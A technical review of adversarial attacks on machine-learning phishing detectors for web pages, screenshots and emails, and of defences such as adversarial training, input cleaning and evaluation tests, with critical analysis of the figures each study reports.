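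*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) proves that if the assumed costs are even slightly wrong, a classifier with perfect accuracy under them might do no better than random guessing under the true costs. This is a worst case, and the fall from 0.099 to 0.051 on Twitter was much milder.

The verified properties that Chen and colleagues developed in 2021 avoid part of the problem by letting a low-cost feature take any value. The developer only has to decide which features are low-cost, not how far each one can move. The detector is still unprotected against changes to a low-cost feature that the developer has classed as high-cost. Developers can look for such features by rerunning the attack with each high-cost feature treated as low-cost in turn, and seeing which change lowers the evasion cost most.

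## Adversarial training on page source and screenshots

Cost ratings and monotonicity constraints require a list of individual features that a developer can review. Some newer detectors have no such list because they take the page's HTML as text, or a screenshot, and training determines which patterns the neural network relies on. Developers can still train these networks on perturbed pages. They can also clean the input by removing or undoing suspicious edits before the page reaches the network.

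### Fifteen edits against a language model

PhishLang is a browser-based phishing detector built on MobileBERT, a small language model. The model accepts only a limited amount of text, so a parser first reduces the HTML to the parts that carry meaning or do something, such as headings, links, forms, buttons and scripts. On ordinary test pages, the model detected 96% of the phishing pages.

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *PhishLang*, attacked it with 15 of the 16 HTML edits from Montaruli and colleagues, leaving out the fake site icon because the parser ignores icons. For each of 6,725 phishing pages, a search program had 35 queries to find the edits that most reduced the detector's confidence. PhishLang missed 899 of the edited pages, a robust detection rate of 86.6%. After six patches it missed 91, a rate of 98.6%. The patches do the following:

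1. Skip elements that carry a "hidden" marker.
2. Skip elements that the page's style sheet hides.
3. Check whether links and forms lead to real destinations, because some edits replace the destination with a placeholder such as `#!`.
4. Decode scripts that the phisher has turned into a string of letters and digits, and retrain the model on pages with such scripts.
5. Retrain the model on pages that disguise disabled buttons.
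6. Retrain the model on pages that disguise hidden form fields.

The first three patches and the decoding in the fourth clean the input. The rest is adversarial training on pages where the edit in question harmed detection the most.

| Edit | Patch | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden links, blocks and frames, fake copyright notice (eight edits) | 1 and 2, cleaning | 4.1–15.0% | 0% |
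| New destinations for forms and internal links (two edits) | 3, cleaning | 4.9% and 7.9% | 0% |
| Disguised external links | 3, cleaning | 19.0% | 1.7% |
| Encoded scripts | 4, cleaning and retraining | 20.9% | 1.5% |
| Disguised disabled buttons | 5, retraining | 17.2% | 1.1% |
| Disguised hidden fields | 6, retraining | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| Swapped page title | Variant of 6 that blocks scripts while reading the title | 11.3% | 0.6% |

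Saha Roy and Nilizadeh write that patch 3 stopped disguised external links completely, but their results include the 1.7% shown here. The percentages can't be shares of the whole test set, since the figure is 20.9% for encoded scripts alone and only 13.4% for all the edits together. Each may be a share of the pages on which that edit did the most damage.

Patches 1 and 2 worked completely because the parser discards whatever the edit added, but it can only discard what it recognises as hidden. White text on a white background, as on the Northbank page, would still reach the model. An attacker who knew about patch 1 might exploit it by marking the login form as hidden and having a script reveal it once the page loads, so that the parser would skip the most suspicious part of the page. The 15 edits included neither trick.

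The 98.6% also warrants caution because the patched model apparently did better on edited pages than the original did on unedited ones. The original missed about 4% of unedited phishing pages, or roughly 270 in a test set of this size. Better training could explain the improvement, but Saha Roy and Nilizadeh made their edited pages from the test set and don't say whether they kept the pages used for retraining out of the final test.

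PhishLang did worst on pages that use JavaScript to hide the phishing content until a trigger such as a mouse movement. Even with the patches, it missed 29 of 198 such pages. The original data contained only 715 of them, so the researchers collected 411 more, added edited copies and retrained the model again. Its detection rate on these pages rose from about 85% to 97%, which suggests that a shortage of examples was part of the problem.

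The patches don't seem to have made the detector worse on live traffic. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh ran the original version on 42.7 million domains, and it flagged 25,796 sites. The patched version flagged 27,574, and in hand-checked samples the share of regular phishing alarms that were correct rose from 94.5% to 96.0%.

The false-positive rate is harder to estimate. The laboratory results imply a rate of about 4%, which would have produced well over a million false alarms in the live scan, many times the number of alarms it actually raised. The legitimate pages in the two tests must have been very different, and it isn't clear which set is closer to what people visit in a browser.

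### A second model for edited pages

Retraining changes the weights that made a detector accurate on ordinary pages. To avoid this, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Phishing Website Detectors* (Gao, Samtani and Shah, 2025) keeps the original detector unchanged and adds a second model that checks only the pages the first one classifies as legitimate.

The second model is an autoencoder, a network that condenses a page and rebuilds it, much like SpecularNet by Song and colleagues. Gao and colleagues reversed the training, using only edited phishing pages, so that their model would rebuild those accurately and legitimate pages badly. When the original detector passes a page, the combined system gives it the score

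0.5 / (1 + error / 0.005)

where the error measures how far the rebuilt page is from the original. A score above 0.25 means phishing. An error of 0.0025 gives a score of 0.33, so the system flags the page, while an error of 0.01 gives 0.17 and the page passes.

Gao and colleagues trained the original detector, a neural network that used the HTML, on 16,000 pages and tested it on 2,000 phishing and 2,000 legitimate ones. They used the attack by Montaruli and colleagues to turn 1,928 phishing pages from the training set into pages that evaded the detector. They then compared three defences: retraining from scratch with these pages added, fine-tuning the existing detector on these pages alone, and adding the autoencoder. They ran the attack again on each defended detector.

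| Detector | Clean detection rate | False-positive rate | Pages that evaded | Robust detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.0% | 20.0% | 461 | 73.0% |
| Retrained from scratch | 93.3% | 13.9% | 148–460 | 70–86% |
| Fine-tuned, 2 passes | 96.8% | 21.1% | 148–460 | 74–89% |
| Fine-tuned, 5 passes | 97.3% | 23.8% | 148–460 | 74–90% |
| Fine-tuned, 9 passes | 98.0% | 31.1% | 148–460 | 75–91% |
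| Original plus autoencoder | 96.1% | 20.8% | 147 | 88.7% |

The ranges reflect the paper's statement that every defence let fewer pages through than the original detector, and that the autoencoder let the fewest through. The paper also reports that longer fine-tuning made the detector more robust.

Adding the autoencoder raised the robust detection rate by almost 16 percentage points and the false-positive rate by less than one. This is a good trade-off, although the original detector already flagged a fifth of legitimate pages as phishing.

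The results only weakly support the idea that retraining harms performance on unedited pages. The retrained detector caught slightly less phishing but raised 31% fewer false alarms, and its overall accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.7%. Gao and colleagues trained it for longer than the original, so the effect of the edited pages alone is unknown. Fine-tuning caused many more false alarms, but its training data contained no legitimate pages. Training on phishing alone pushes a model towards flagging everything, so mixing in legitimate pages might have prevented much of the increase.

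The autoencoder may have learned to recognise the attack program's edits more than phishing. It caught one of the 80 unedited phishing pages that the original detector had missed. The program leaves traces, such as links added ten at a time, and a phisher who edited pages some other way would leave different traces.

### Noise in screenshots

Invisible HTML edits don't affect a detector that uses only a screenshot, so an attacker has to change the image. Researchers often simulate this by adding noise to the pixels with a gradient attack.

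VisualPhishNet, a detector from 2020, compares a page's screenshot with screenshots of 155 trusted websites and flags a close match as a likely imitation. Blurring, darkening and similar distortions, even strong ones, lowered the share of phishing pages it matched to the right website by at most 6.7%. But noise that an attacker calculates from the model's gradients lowered it more, by 10.5%, at a strength of 0.005, which is little more than one step on the usual 255-step scale of pixel brightness.

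VisualPhishNet's developers then fine-tuned it with gradient noise in half of the training examples and calculated new noise against the fine-tuned model. At a noise level of 0.005, performance almost recovered, with the loss in matching shrinking to 2.5% and the area under the ROC curve only 0.07% below normal. At 0.01, which a person can notice, the loss shrank from 22.8% to 9.8%.

Training on ordinary distortion helps a detector handle real screenshots, but it doesn't test the detector against an attacker. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) describes a screenshot detector whose false-positive rate fell by 11% after its developers added compression artefacts, changes of scale and similar effects to the training images.

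In *PP3D*, King, Ozen and colleagues (2025) tried much stronger gradient noise. Their detector targets pages that manipulate people into unsafe actions, such as calling a fake support line, downloading fake software or allowing notifications from a scam site. It is not meant for fake login pages. It uses the screenshot and the text that character-recognition software extracts from it.

King and colleagues' attack had five levels. Each added gradient noise to the image and used a language model to alter the extracted text, from a few typos at level 1 to near nonsense at level 5. Each pass of adversarial training used 10,000 clean pairs of image and text and 10,000 perturbed pairs, 2,000 from each level. They call this a curriculum, but every pass mixes all the levels instead of moving from easy to hard. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

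| Level | Largest change per pixel, out of 255 | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 96.8% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 81.6% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 8 | 84.0% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 16 | 56.4% | 98.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 4.0% | 99.4% |

This is a large recovery, with no measured loss on clean pages. But King and colleagues don't say whether they calculated new noise against the retrained model, as VisualPhishNet did. If they didn't, noise calculated against that model could succeed more often.

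They also don't say how many of the perturbed training pairs came from legitimate pages. If few did, the detector might mistake legitimate pages for phishing when the character-recognition software misreads them.

Pixel noise is hard to deliver because a phisher controls the page but not the screenshot. The noise would have to still work on different screen sizes and after the resizing that PP3D applies to every image. King and colleagues also altered the extracted text directly, without finding an image that would make the software misread the text. Their test is therefore closer to a feature-space attack than to one that edits the page.

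Phishers can change how a page looks in simpler ways than adding gradient noise. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) reports that logo changes, such as writing "facebook" in capitals and another font, can seriously weaken detectors that identify a brand by its logo, and that removing the logo defeats them. Detectors that compare whole screenshots were more robust. Training on gradient noise may not prepare a model for a missing logo.

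### Choosing how far to trust the HTML

If a detector uses both the HTML and the screenshot, its developer can train it to rely on the screenshot when the HTML may be misleading. *DeltaPhish* (Corona, Biggio and colleagues, 2017), which produced the δPhish collection, looks for phishing pages on hacked websites by comparing each page with the site's homepage. One classifier compares the HTML, another compares the screenshots, and a third, trained in this way, combines their scores.

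The HTML classifier was more accurate than the screenshot classifier on ordinary pages, so the third classifier learned to rely on it heavily in ordinary training. Corona and colleagues therefore trained another version with a 30% share of simulated attacks. Each simulated attack kept a page's screenshot score and replaced its HTML score with a random number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a phishing page scores 0.9 on HTML and 0.8 on its screenshot, and the phisher's edits lower the HTML score to 0.1. The ordinary detector may now classify the page as legitimate. The adversarially trained detector is more likely to flag it, because it was trained on phishing pages with low HTML scores and high screenshot scores. However, it is also more likely to flag a legitimate page that looks unlike its site's homepage.

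In the tests, changing one HTML feature was enough to evade the HTML classifier. The ordinary combination's detection rate also fell steeply, but the version trained on simulated attacks still caught more than 70% of phishing at a false-positive rate of 1%. This version did slightly worse than the ordinary combination on unedited pages.

A larger share of simulated attacks gives more protection against misleading HTML but worse results on ordinary pages. Corona and colleagues report results only for a 30% share, so they don't show how much performance on ordinary pages falls as robustness rises.

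They also tried taking the higher of the two scores, with no training. This did as well as the ordinary combination on unedited pages, and was about as robust as the trained version once the attacker had changed several features. The trained version was better only when the attacker changed a single feature. For many developers, the simple rule would be the better choice.

### What each study counted as an attack

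| Study | What the attack changed | How test attacks compared with training attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Saha Roy and Nilizadeh | HTML, with 15 edits | Same edits and search program |
| Gao and colleagues | HTML, with 16 edits | Same edits and search program, run again on each defended detector |
| VisualPhishNet | Pixels | Same method, with new noise for the retrained model |
| King and colleagues | Pixels and extracted text | Same method and same five levels |
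| Corona and colleagues | HTML feature values | Random scores in training, altered features in testing |

Only DeltaPhish was tested on a different kind of attack from the one it was trained on. Its protection carried over because the random scores covered every score the HTML classifier could produce, whatever edit the phisher made. The developer had to guess which classifier the attacker would fool, but didn't have to guess how. That guess matters because Corona and colleagues never attacked the screenshot classifier, and PP3D's 4% detection rate before adversarial training shows how badly a detector that relies on screenshots can fail.

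PhishLang and the detector that Gao and colleagues used both caught 96% of unedited phishing pages, and both faced nearly the same edits. Before any defence was added, PhishLang caught 86.6% under attack and the other detector caught 73.0%. The two tests used different pages and query limits, but PhishLang's parser may have helped, because it discards code that some of the edits change.

For both detectors, the published gains apply to edits the developers had already studied. A harder test would leave a few edits out of the patches and training data, and use them only in the final attack. This would have taken little extra work, because both teams already had a program that makes the edits one at a time.

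## Adversarial training and text cleaning for phishing emails

Many email detectors classify a message by its words, so a perturbation is an edit to the text. The edited email must still be readable and convincing to the recipient. Phishers can disguise single words, for example by writing "acc0unt" for "account", or make the same request in different words. A program can often restore disguised words before classification, but this does not help against rewording, because the words are already correct.

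How much a disguised word harms detection depends on how the model processes text. A word-frequency detector has no weight for "acc0unt", so it can't use the word as evidence. DistilBERT, a small language model, breaks unfamiliar words into fragments that may have little to do with accounts. A character-level network processes text one character at a time, so it can learn that "acc0unt" and "account" are nearly the same.

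### Training on misspelled emails

In *Every Character Counts*, Chiper and Ionescu tested three character-level networks small enough to run on a laptop. CharCNN detects patterns in short runs of characters, while CharGRU and CharBiLSTM process the text in sequence. All three use only the first 1,500 characters of an email.

The data came from 11 public collections, with 108,032 phishing and 119,941 legitimate emails before deduplication. The collections include business emails from Enron, messages from a linguistics mailing list, and the Nazario and Nigerian fraud collections. But more than half of the emails labelled phishing come from the TREC spam collections, so the networks learned to recognise spam at least as much as phishing.

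The attack, DeepWordBug, swaps, replaces, deletes and inserts characters. Adversarial training added edited copies of 40% of the phishing training emails. These copies had up to 20% of their characters changed, compared with 10% in testing. Each table cell gives accuracy, then F1.

| Network | Ordinary training, unedited emails | Ordinary training, edited emails | Adversarial training, edited emails |
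|---|---|---|---|
| CharCNN | 93.7% / 74.0% | 91.3% / 75.6% | 95.2% / 89.3% |
| CharGRU | 97.7% / 97.7% | 96.0% / 95.6% | 98.6% / 98.5% |
| CharBiLSTM | 96.6% / 96.6% | 96.0% / 95.7% | 98.1% / 97.5% |

The CharCNN figures are unreliable. On unedited emails, the model's reported average recall, weighted by class size, is 75.8%, while its reported accuracy is 93.7%. These two measures are always equal, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

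The other two networks did better on edited emails after adversarial training than they had originally done on unedited ones. But they may have learned to treat misspelling as a sign of phishing, because only phishing emails received artificial misspellings in training and apparently in testing too. Chiper and Ionescu don't report how the retrained networks did on unedited emails, so any drop in performance on those is unknown.

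The attack also did little harm to begin with, lowering CharGRU's accuracy by less than two points, even though the limit on edits was generous. Changing 10% of a 1,500-character email means 150 edits, or more than one for every two words. Phishers would have reason to make fewer, since participants in Yuan and colleagues' user studies quickly noticed typos.

### Adding noise to both classes

In *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, Sajad (2025) added character noise to a random 30% of all training emails, changing about 10% of the characters in each, often to look-alikes such as "0" for "o". Because the noise was also added to legitimate emails, misspelling is a much less useful shortcut for detecting phishing.

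Sajad combined this with gradient-based adversarial training on DistilBERT's embeddings, the numbers that represent each fragment of text. The table gives accuracy on a collection of about 18,650 emails, with noise added to the test emails.

| Training | No noise | 5% of characters | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
| Embedding attack | 98.0% | 95.8% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
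| Character noise | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Both | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

Character noise produced nearly all the gain. The embedding attack only slightly changes the numbers that represent the text, whereas a real misspelling can replace one fragment with several others.

Noise also caused false alarms in the ordinary model. About 61% of the emails were legitimate, so a model that missed every phishing email but raised no false alarms would still have been 61% accurate. The ordinary model was 54.5% accurate, so it must have flagged at least a tenth of the legitimate emails.

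Training on noise doesn't seem to have hurt performance on unedited emails, so it is easy to recommend as a defence against typos. However, the test noise was random, whereas an attacker would choose the words that matter most to the detector. Sajad also reports similar gains on a second collection, CEAS, but trained new models on it. The method therefore works on two datasets, but this result doesn't show that a model trained on one is robust on the other.

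### Undoing the edits

Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, tried to repair the text before classifying it. Their basic cleaning, which is common in text classification, does the following:

- translates emails in other languages into English
- replaces web addresses, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders
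- converts everything to lower case
- removes numbers, special characters and very common words

The full version also splits words that have been run together and corrects spelling by changing at most two characters per word. In one example, "settlment" becomes "settlement", "apayment" becomes "a payment" and "travelagency" becomes "travel agency".

Basic cleaning alone could make "acc0unt" harder to recognize, because deleting the zero leaves "accunt", which is unlikely to be in the model's vocabulary. The spelling corrector can then add an "o" to get "account". It could also change the "u" to an "e" and get "accent", so recovering the right word depends on whether the corrector ranks the more common word first.

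Kulal and colleagues trained their detectors on phishing emails from 2005 to 2014 and tested them on phishing from 2015 to 2024, with legitimate emails from Enron in both sets. This is a harder and more realistic test than a random split. Full cleaning raised F1 on the later emails for only nine of the 15 combinations of model and text features, although they conclude that it consistently improved results. For the best combination, a neural network using word embeddings, cleaning raised the detection rate from 90.1% to 93.1%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from about 3.6% to 5.5%, and F1 fell from 86.6% to 84.4%.

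Cleaning was much more useful against character attacks. Kulal and colleagues ran four attacks on 498 phishing emails from the later period, then cleaned the emails that had evaded detection and classified them again. The table shows how many of the cleaned emails the detector caught.

| Attack | Logistic regression, basic cleaning | Logistic regression, full cleaning | Neural network, basic cleaning | Neural network, full cleaning |
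|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 67 of 423 (16%) | 406 of 431 (94%) | 58 of 318 (18%) | 366 of 412 (89%) |
| Pruthi (typing errors) | 3 of 35 (9%) | 14 of 25 (56%) | 2 of 28 (7%) | 27 of 51 (53%) |
| TextBugger | 115 of 320 (36%) | 232 of 415 (56%) | 115 of 277 (42%) | 257 of 408 (63%) |
| The researchers' own | 53 of 365 (15%) | 350 of 374 (94%) | 61 of 276 (22%) | 340 of 382 (89%) |

Full cleaning recovered fewer of the TextBugger emails than of the DeepWordBug emails, probably because TextBugger altered more than half of the words and DeepWordBug only about a fifth. A corrector does well when most of the message is intact, and even if it fails on a few words, the rest may be enough to identify the email as phishing. With a support vector machine, though, basic cleaning recovered more of the DeepWordBug emails than full cleaning did, an exception to the overall pattern.

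The neural network trained on fully cleaned text was also easier to fool before the cleaner ran. DeepWordBug succeeded in 95% of its attempts on that network and 69% on the one trained with basic cleaning. A model that has seen few misspellings in training may handle them badly, so it depends on the cleaner to catch them. If emails that failed to evade the network were still detected after cleaning, the system with full cleaning would catch 389 of the 498 emails (78%) under DeepWordBug, compared with 40% for the one with basic cleaning.

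### Edits that survive cleaning

In these tests, the attacks targeted the classifier, and the emails were cleaned afterwards. An adaptive attacker would clean each edited email before checking its score and keep only the edits that still worked. For instance, if the cleaner deletes digits, "10gin" becomes "gin", a correctly spelled word that the corrector would leave unchanged. Converting look-alike characters back to letters before deleting digits would fix this problem. Phishers could also make changes too large for the two-character limit, or swap one real word for another.

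Cleaning can also remove evidence of phishing. A misspelled brand name is a good reason to distrust an email, and correcting it makes the message look more genuine. Replacing every web address with the same placeholder hides whether a link goes to the bank or to the phisher. A developer could avoid both problems by giving the classifier the cleaned text, the original addresses and a record of what the cleaner changed.

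Cleaning is the better choice when an altered word has one obvious original. A single rule that turns "0" back into "o" inside words covers every word, while a retrained model has to learn the substitution from examples. Retraining makes more sense when the original is uncertain, because the model can use the surrounding words and doesn't have to choose a single spelling. The two methods can be combined, but none of these studies compares them on the same emails.

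Neither character noise nor spelling correction helps much against rewording. A phisher could change "Your Northbank account will be suspended unless you log in within 24 hours" to "Your Northbank statement is ready to view online", with the same link and perfect spelling. Sajad's hardened model missed a phishing email of this kind, which mentioned a "minor issue" with a subscription renewal and politely asked the recipient to review an attachment. The model labelled it legitimate with 71% confidence.

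### Does a language model start out more robust?

A language model learns about words in context, which might make it harder to fool than a word-frequency model. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, compared the language model DistilBERT with a logistic regression based on word and word-pair frequencies. They drew the training data for both from the same 82,255 emails and tested both on 275 altered emails from a 2023 dataset. Attack programs had changed characters in some of these emails and substituted words in others.

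| Model | Detection rate, ordinary test | False-positive rate, ordinary test | Detection rate, altered emails | False-positive rate, altered emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.7% | 1.6% | 87.1% | 69.6% |
| DistilBERT | 98.8% | 0.7% | 90.8% | 75.9% |

Overall accuracy fell from about 99% to 64% for both models. Ahmed and Pourmoafi conclude that neither is meaningfully more robust, and the error counts support this conclusion. DistilBERT missed 15 of the 163 altered phishing emails and logistic regression missed 21, but DistilBERT also flagged seven more of the 112 legitimate ones than logistic regression did.

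The 64% is weaker evidence about evasion than it seems, because most of the errors were false alarms on altered legitimate emails, and phishers have no reason to make legitimate emails look suspicious. The altered emails also came from a different source than the training data, so some of the false alarms might have occurred without any alteration. Ahmed and Pourmoafi didn't test the unaltered versions.

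The models failed on partly different emails, with 24 that only logistic regression misclassified and 25 that only DistilBERT did. Combining them might therefore help, though how much depends on how their outputs are combined. Flagging an email when either model flags it would catch more phishing but add to an already very high number of false alarms.

Much larger language models can do better on reworded phishing. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models, all since superseded, on 189 phishing emails rewritten to avoid detection. GPT-4o missed eight, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 and Grok-3 missed none. But Grok-3 was the least accurate on a balanced set of ordinary emails, at 88% compared with 95% and 94% for the other two, so it may have been more inclined to flag any email as phishing.

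### Retraining on emails written by language models

Language models make rewording easy, and the result often reads better than the original. Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, had GPT-4o rephrase 600 phishing emails. Gmail's spam filter missed 11 of the originals and 117 of the versions GPT-4o wrote with the help of a few examples. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) likewise found that simple paraphrasing weakened both traditional and language-model detectors, though it weakened the language models less.

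Afane and colleagues then retrained three simple classifiers on data that included phishing emails rephrased by GPT-4 or Llama 3. On rephrased phishing emails, average accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points for logistic regression, 10 for naive Bayes and 13 for a support vector machine, which reached 94.4%.

These gains are useful and took very little work, but the test set contained only phishing emails. A classifier that had learned to flag polished, neutral prose would score just as well, but it would also flag the ordinary emails that many people write with a language model. The data should also include legitimate emails written by the same models.

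A newer dataset only partly meets that need. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a detector whose data includes a language-model collection of 41,333 phishing and 6,242 legitimate emails. The generated phishing emails share more vocabulary with legitimate emails than older phishing does, which makes them good training examples. But 87% of the collection is phishing, so a detector could still learn to treat a language model's style as a warning sign.

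Kulal and colleagues also tested their detectors on 88 phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama, chosen by hand from about 300. Full cleaning helped nine of the 15 combinations and hurt six, and in one case the detection rate fell from 93% to 47%. Language models rarely misspell words, so spelling correction has little to fix in these emails, and the differences probably come mostly from training the detectors on cleaned text.

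### From one generator to another

A developer who retrains on emails from one language model needs to know whether the gain carries over to emails from another. Afane and colleagues could have tested this, because they built separate training sets with GPT-4 and Llama 3, but they don't separate the test results by which model wrote the emails. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a detector on one model's phishing emails and tested it on another's.

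There is good reason to doubt that the gain would carry over fully. In *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested ten existing detectors without retraining them. They generated phishing with six language models, using the same prompts and procedure for each, and the choice of model significantly changed the detection rate of every detector they compared. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek, while a detector based on XGBoost caught 87.8%.

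XGBoost's result is less impressive than it looks, because it probably flagged many legitimate emails too. Both detectors had a Matthews correlation coefficient of only about 0.20 on the DeepSeek test, where 0 is no better than guessing. SecureNet's coefficient was 0.64 on emails written by Llama, so a developer who tested it only on those would have greatly overestimated its performance on DeepSeek's.

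Detection also depends on how the emails are rewritten. Chen and colleagues rewrote each of 1,600 phishing messages in three ways. The detector SecureNet had a coefficient of 0.74 on messages rewritten mostly by swapping in synonyms and 0.46 on messages that a language model could rewrite more freely. Another detector, ScamLLM, fell from 0.57 to 0.01. Retraining on synonym swaps may therefore leave a detector exposed to freer rewriting, even if the same language model produces both.

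The generators' emails differed most in how they requested action from the victim. Direct instructions about a link or page appeared in 37% of the GPT emails and 84% of the Gemini emails. Under free rewriting, the emails that detectors missed were much less likely to contain an explicit request to log in or submit information. A detector that has learned to recognise one model's requests may miss another's.

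This suggests training detectors more on what the sender wants the reader to do and less on the email's wording. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier detector that uses language models to check emails for signs of social engineering and feeds the results to a simple classifier. These signs helped the classifier recognise phishing written by language models, even though its developers had trained it only on traditional phishing and legitimate emails.

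## Testing for false alarms and for unforeseen changes

Most of the hardened detectors so far were tested on the same kinds of edits they were trained on, and many of the studies didn't report false alarms. Before deploying such a detector, a developer needs to know how many legitimate pages it will block and how well it detects phishing pages edited in ways nobody foresaw.

### A test in five steps

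A developer can run the test in this order, putting the plain and the hardened detector through every step with the same pages:

1. Choose a false-positive rate that users will tolerate, and set each detector's threshold to produce it on legitimate pages from outside the training data.
2. Measure the detection rate on phishing pages that nobody has perturbed.
3. Perturb those pages with the families from training, and measure the robust detection rate.
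4. Perturb them with families that the training left out.
5. Attack each detector adaptively, using everything the tester knows about the defence.

The threshold comes first because a detector can look robust just by flagging more of everything, as adversarially trained TabNet did. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues ran 451,514 real phishing pages through several detectors that look for imitated brands. PhishZoo caught the most, 78%, but it flagged an even larger share of 2,500 legitimate pages, 94%.

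Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many pages. A detector with a true rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 3,000 unrelated pages. On 10,000 pages it would raise about ten, which is enough for a rough estimate. The pages should also come from different sites. The 2,500 pages that Ji and colleagues used were monthly snapshots of 100 sites, so PhishIntention's perfect record on them is weaker evidence than it seems.

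Some of the legitimate test pages should resemble perturbed phishing pages, for example by having hidden menus, shortened links or newly registered domains. A hardened detector is most likely to block these pages by mistake.

The best way to create test attacks is to edit real pages. If the developer has only feature values, the attacks should obey the domain constraints. In ordinarily trained networks, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between resistance to attacks that ignored these constraints and resistance to attacks that obeyed them. A developer who tests without the constraints could therefore choose the wrong model.

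### Weighing extra detections against false alarms

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000,000 pages that people visit, 1,000 are phishing, and phishers have perturbed 200 of those. The plain detector catches 95% of ordinary phishing and 10% of perturbed phishing, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The hardened detector catches 94% of ordinary phishing and 60% of perturbed phishing, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

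| | Plain detector | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing caught, of 800 | 760 | 752 |
| Perturbed phishing caught, of 200 | 20 | 120 |
| All phishing caught | 780 | 872 |
| False alarms, of 999,000 legitimate pages | 999 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 44% | 15% |

Hardening catches 92 more phishing pages and adds 3,996 false alarms, or about 43 for each extra page caught. A bank checking links in staff email might accept that ratio, but a browser maker probably wouldn't.

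The benefit also depends on how much phishing is perturbed. If that share is p, the hardened detector catches more phishing when

0.94(1 − p) + 0.60p > 0.95(1 − p) + 0.10p

This simplifies to p > 0.01/0.51, or about 2%. Below that share, the hardened detector catches less phishing than the plain one and still raises five times as many false alarms.

These two detectors have different false-positive rates, so the comparison skips the first step of the test. Suppose the developer lowers the plain detector's threshold until it also flags 0.5% of legitimate pages, and it then catches 97% of ordinary and 25% of perturbed phishing pages. Its total catch rises to 826, so hardening accounts for only 46 of the 92 extra pages, and the lower threshold accounts for the other 46.

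The 60% may not hold either. If phishers make edits that the training didn't cover, and the hardened detector catches only 10% of those pages, its total falls to 772, eight fewer than the plain detector caught.

### Why protection against one family may not carry over

Adversarial training makes a model rely less on the features altered in training and more on others, which a different edit may change.

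Suppose the Northbank developer retrains on pages with hidden links and hidden benign phrases. The weights of both content features fall to zero, and the weights of the two URL features double to make up for them. The other weights stay the same. The table gives z, and the detector flags a page when z is at least 0.

| Page | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited phishing page | 2.1, caught | 2.3, caught |
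| With hidden links and the hidden phrase | −0.2, missed | 2.3, caught |
| At a new address with no hyphen or extra parts | 0.7, caught | −0.5, missed |

Retraining completely stopped attacks that used hidden content, but it created a new weakness. Moving the page to a plainer address fooled the retrained detector, although it had not fooled the original. A test that used only hidden content would show a large improvement and would not reveal this weakness.

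Training against one edit can also protect against another when both change the same features in the same direction. For instance, training on hidden links should help against hidden images that lower the same ratio. But two edits that look alike to a person can affect different features, so the developer has to check which features each edit changes.

### Training on unrealistic examples

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) measures how well models trained on unrealistic adversarial examples resist realistic attacks. Unrealistic examples can be much faster to generate. Altering a working Windows program and checking that it still ran took about 45 seconds, while an unrealistic gradient attack on its feature values took two thousandths of a second.

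They tested this on text classification, on traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and on Windows malware. The realistic text attack replaced words with synonyms, and the unrealistic one misspelt them. For botnets and malware, the unrealistic attack was PGD. The realistic botnet attack also changed feature values but kept them consistent with real traffic. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack.

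| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris collection) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic adversarial examples gave a little protection on text, full protection on botnets and almost none on malware. Using four times as many examples brought no further gain on text or malware. Making the malware examples obey domain constraints didn't help either, and accuracy was 75.8%, slightly below the ordinary model's.

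Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how each attack changed the samples. They used cosine similarity to measure whether two attacks moved a sample in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. The similarity was about 0.9 or higher for text and botnets but only 0.39 for malware. The realistic malware edits also moved programs much further than the gradient attack did. In the botnet case, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

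The explanation is convincing for malware, but similarity in direction isn't enough on its own. It was about as high for text as for botnets, but text models gained far less. The unrealistic text examples clustered in a few places while the realistic ones were more spread out, so training on misspellings left much of the realistic examples' range uncovered.

The perfect botnet result also calls for some caution because, for ordinary traffic, the study reports only the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A network that labelled nearly all traffic as botnet traffic would also resist the attack, and this measure might not reveal its false alarms.

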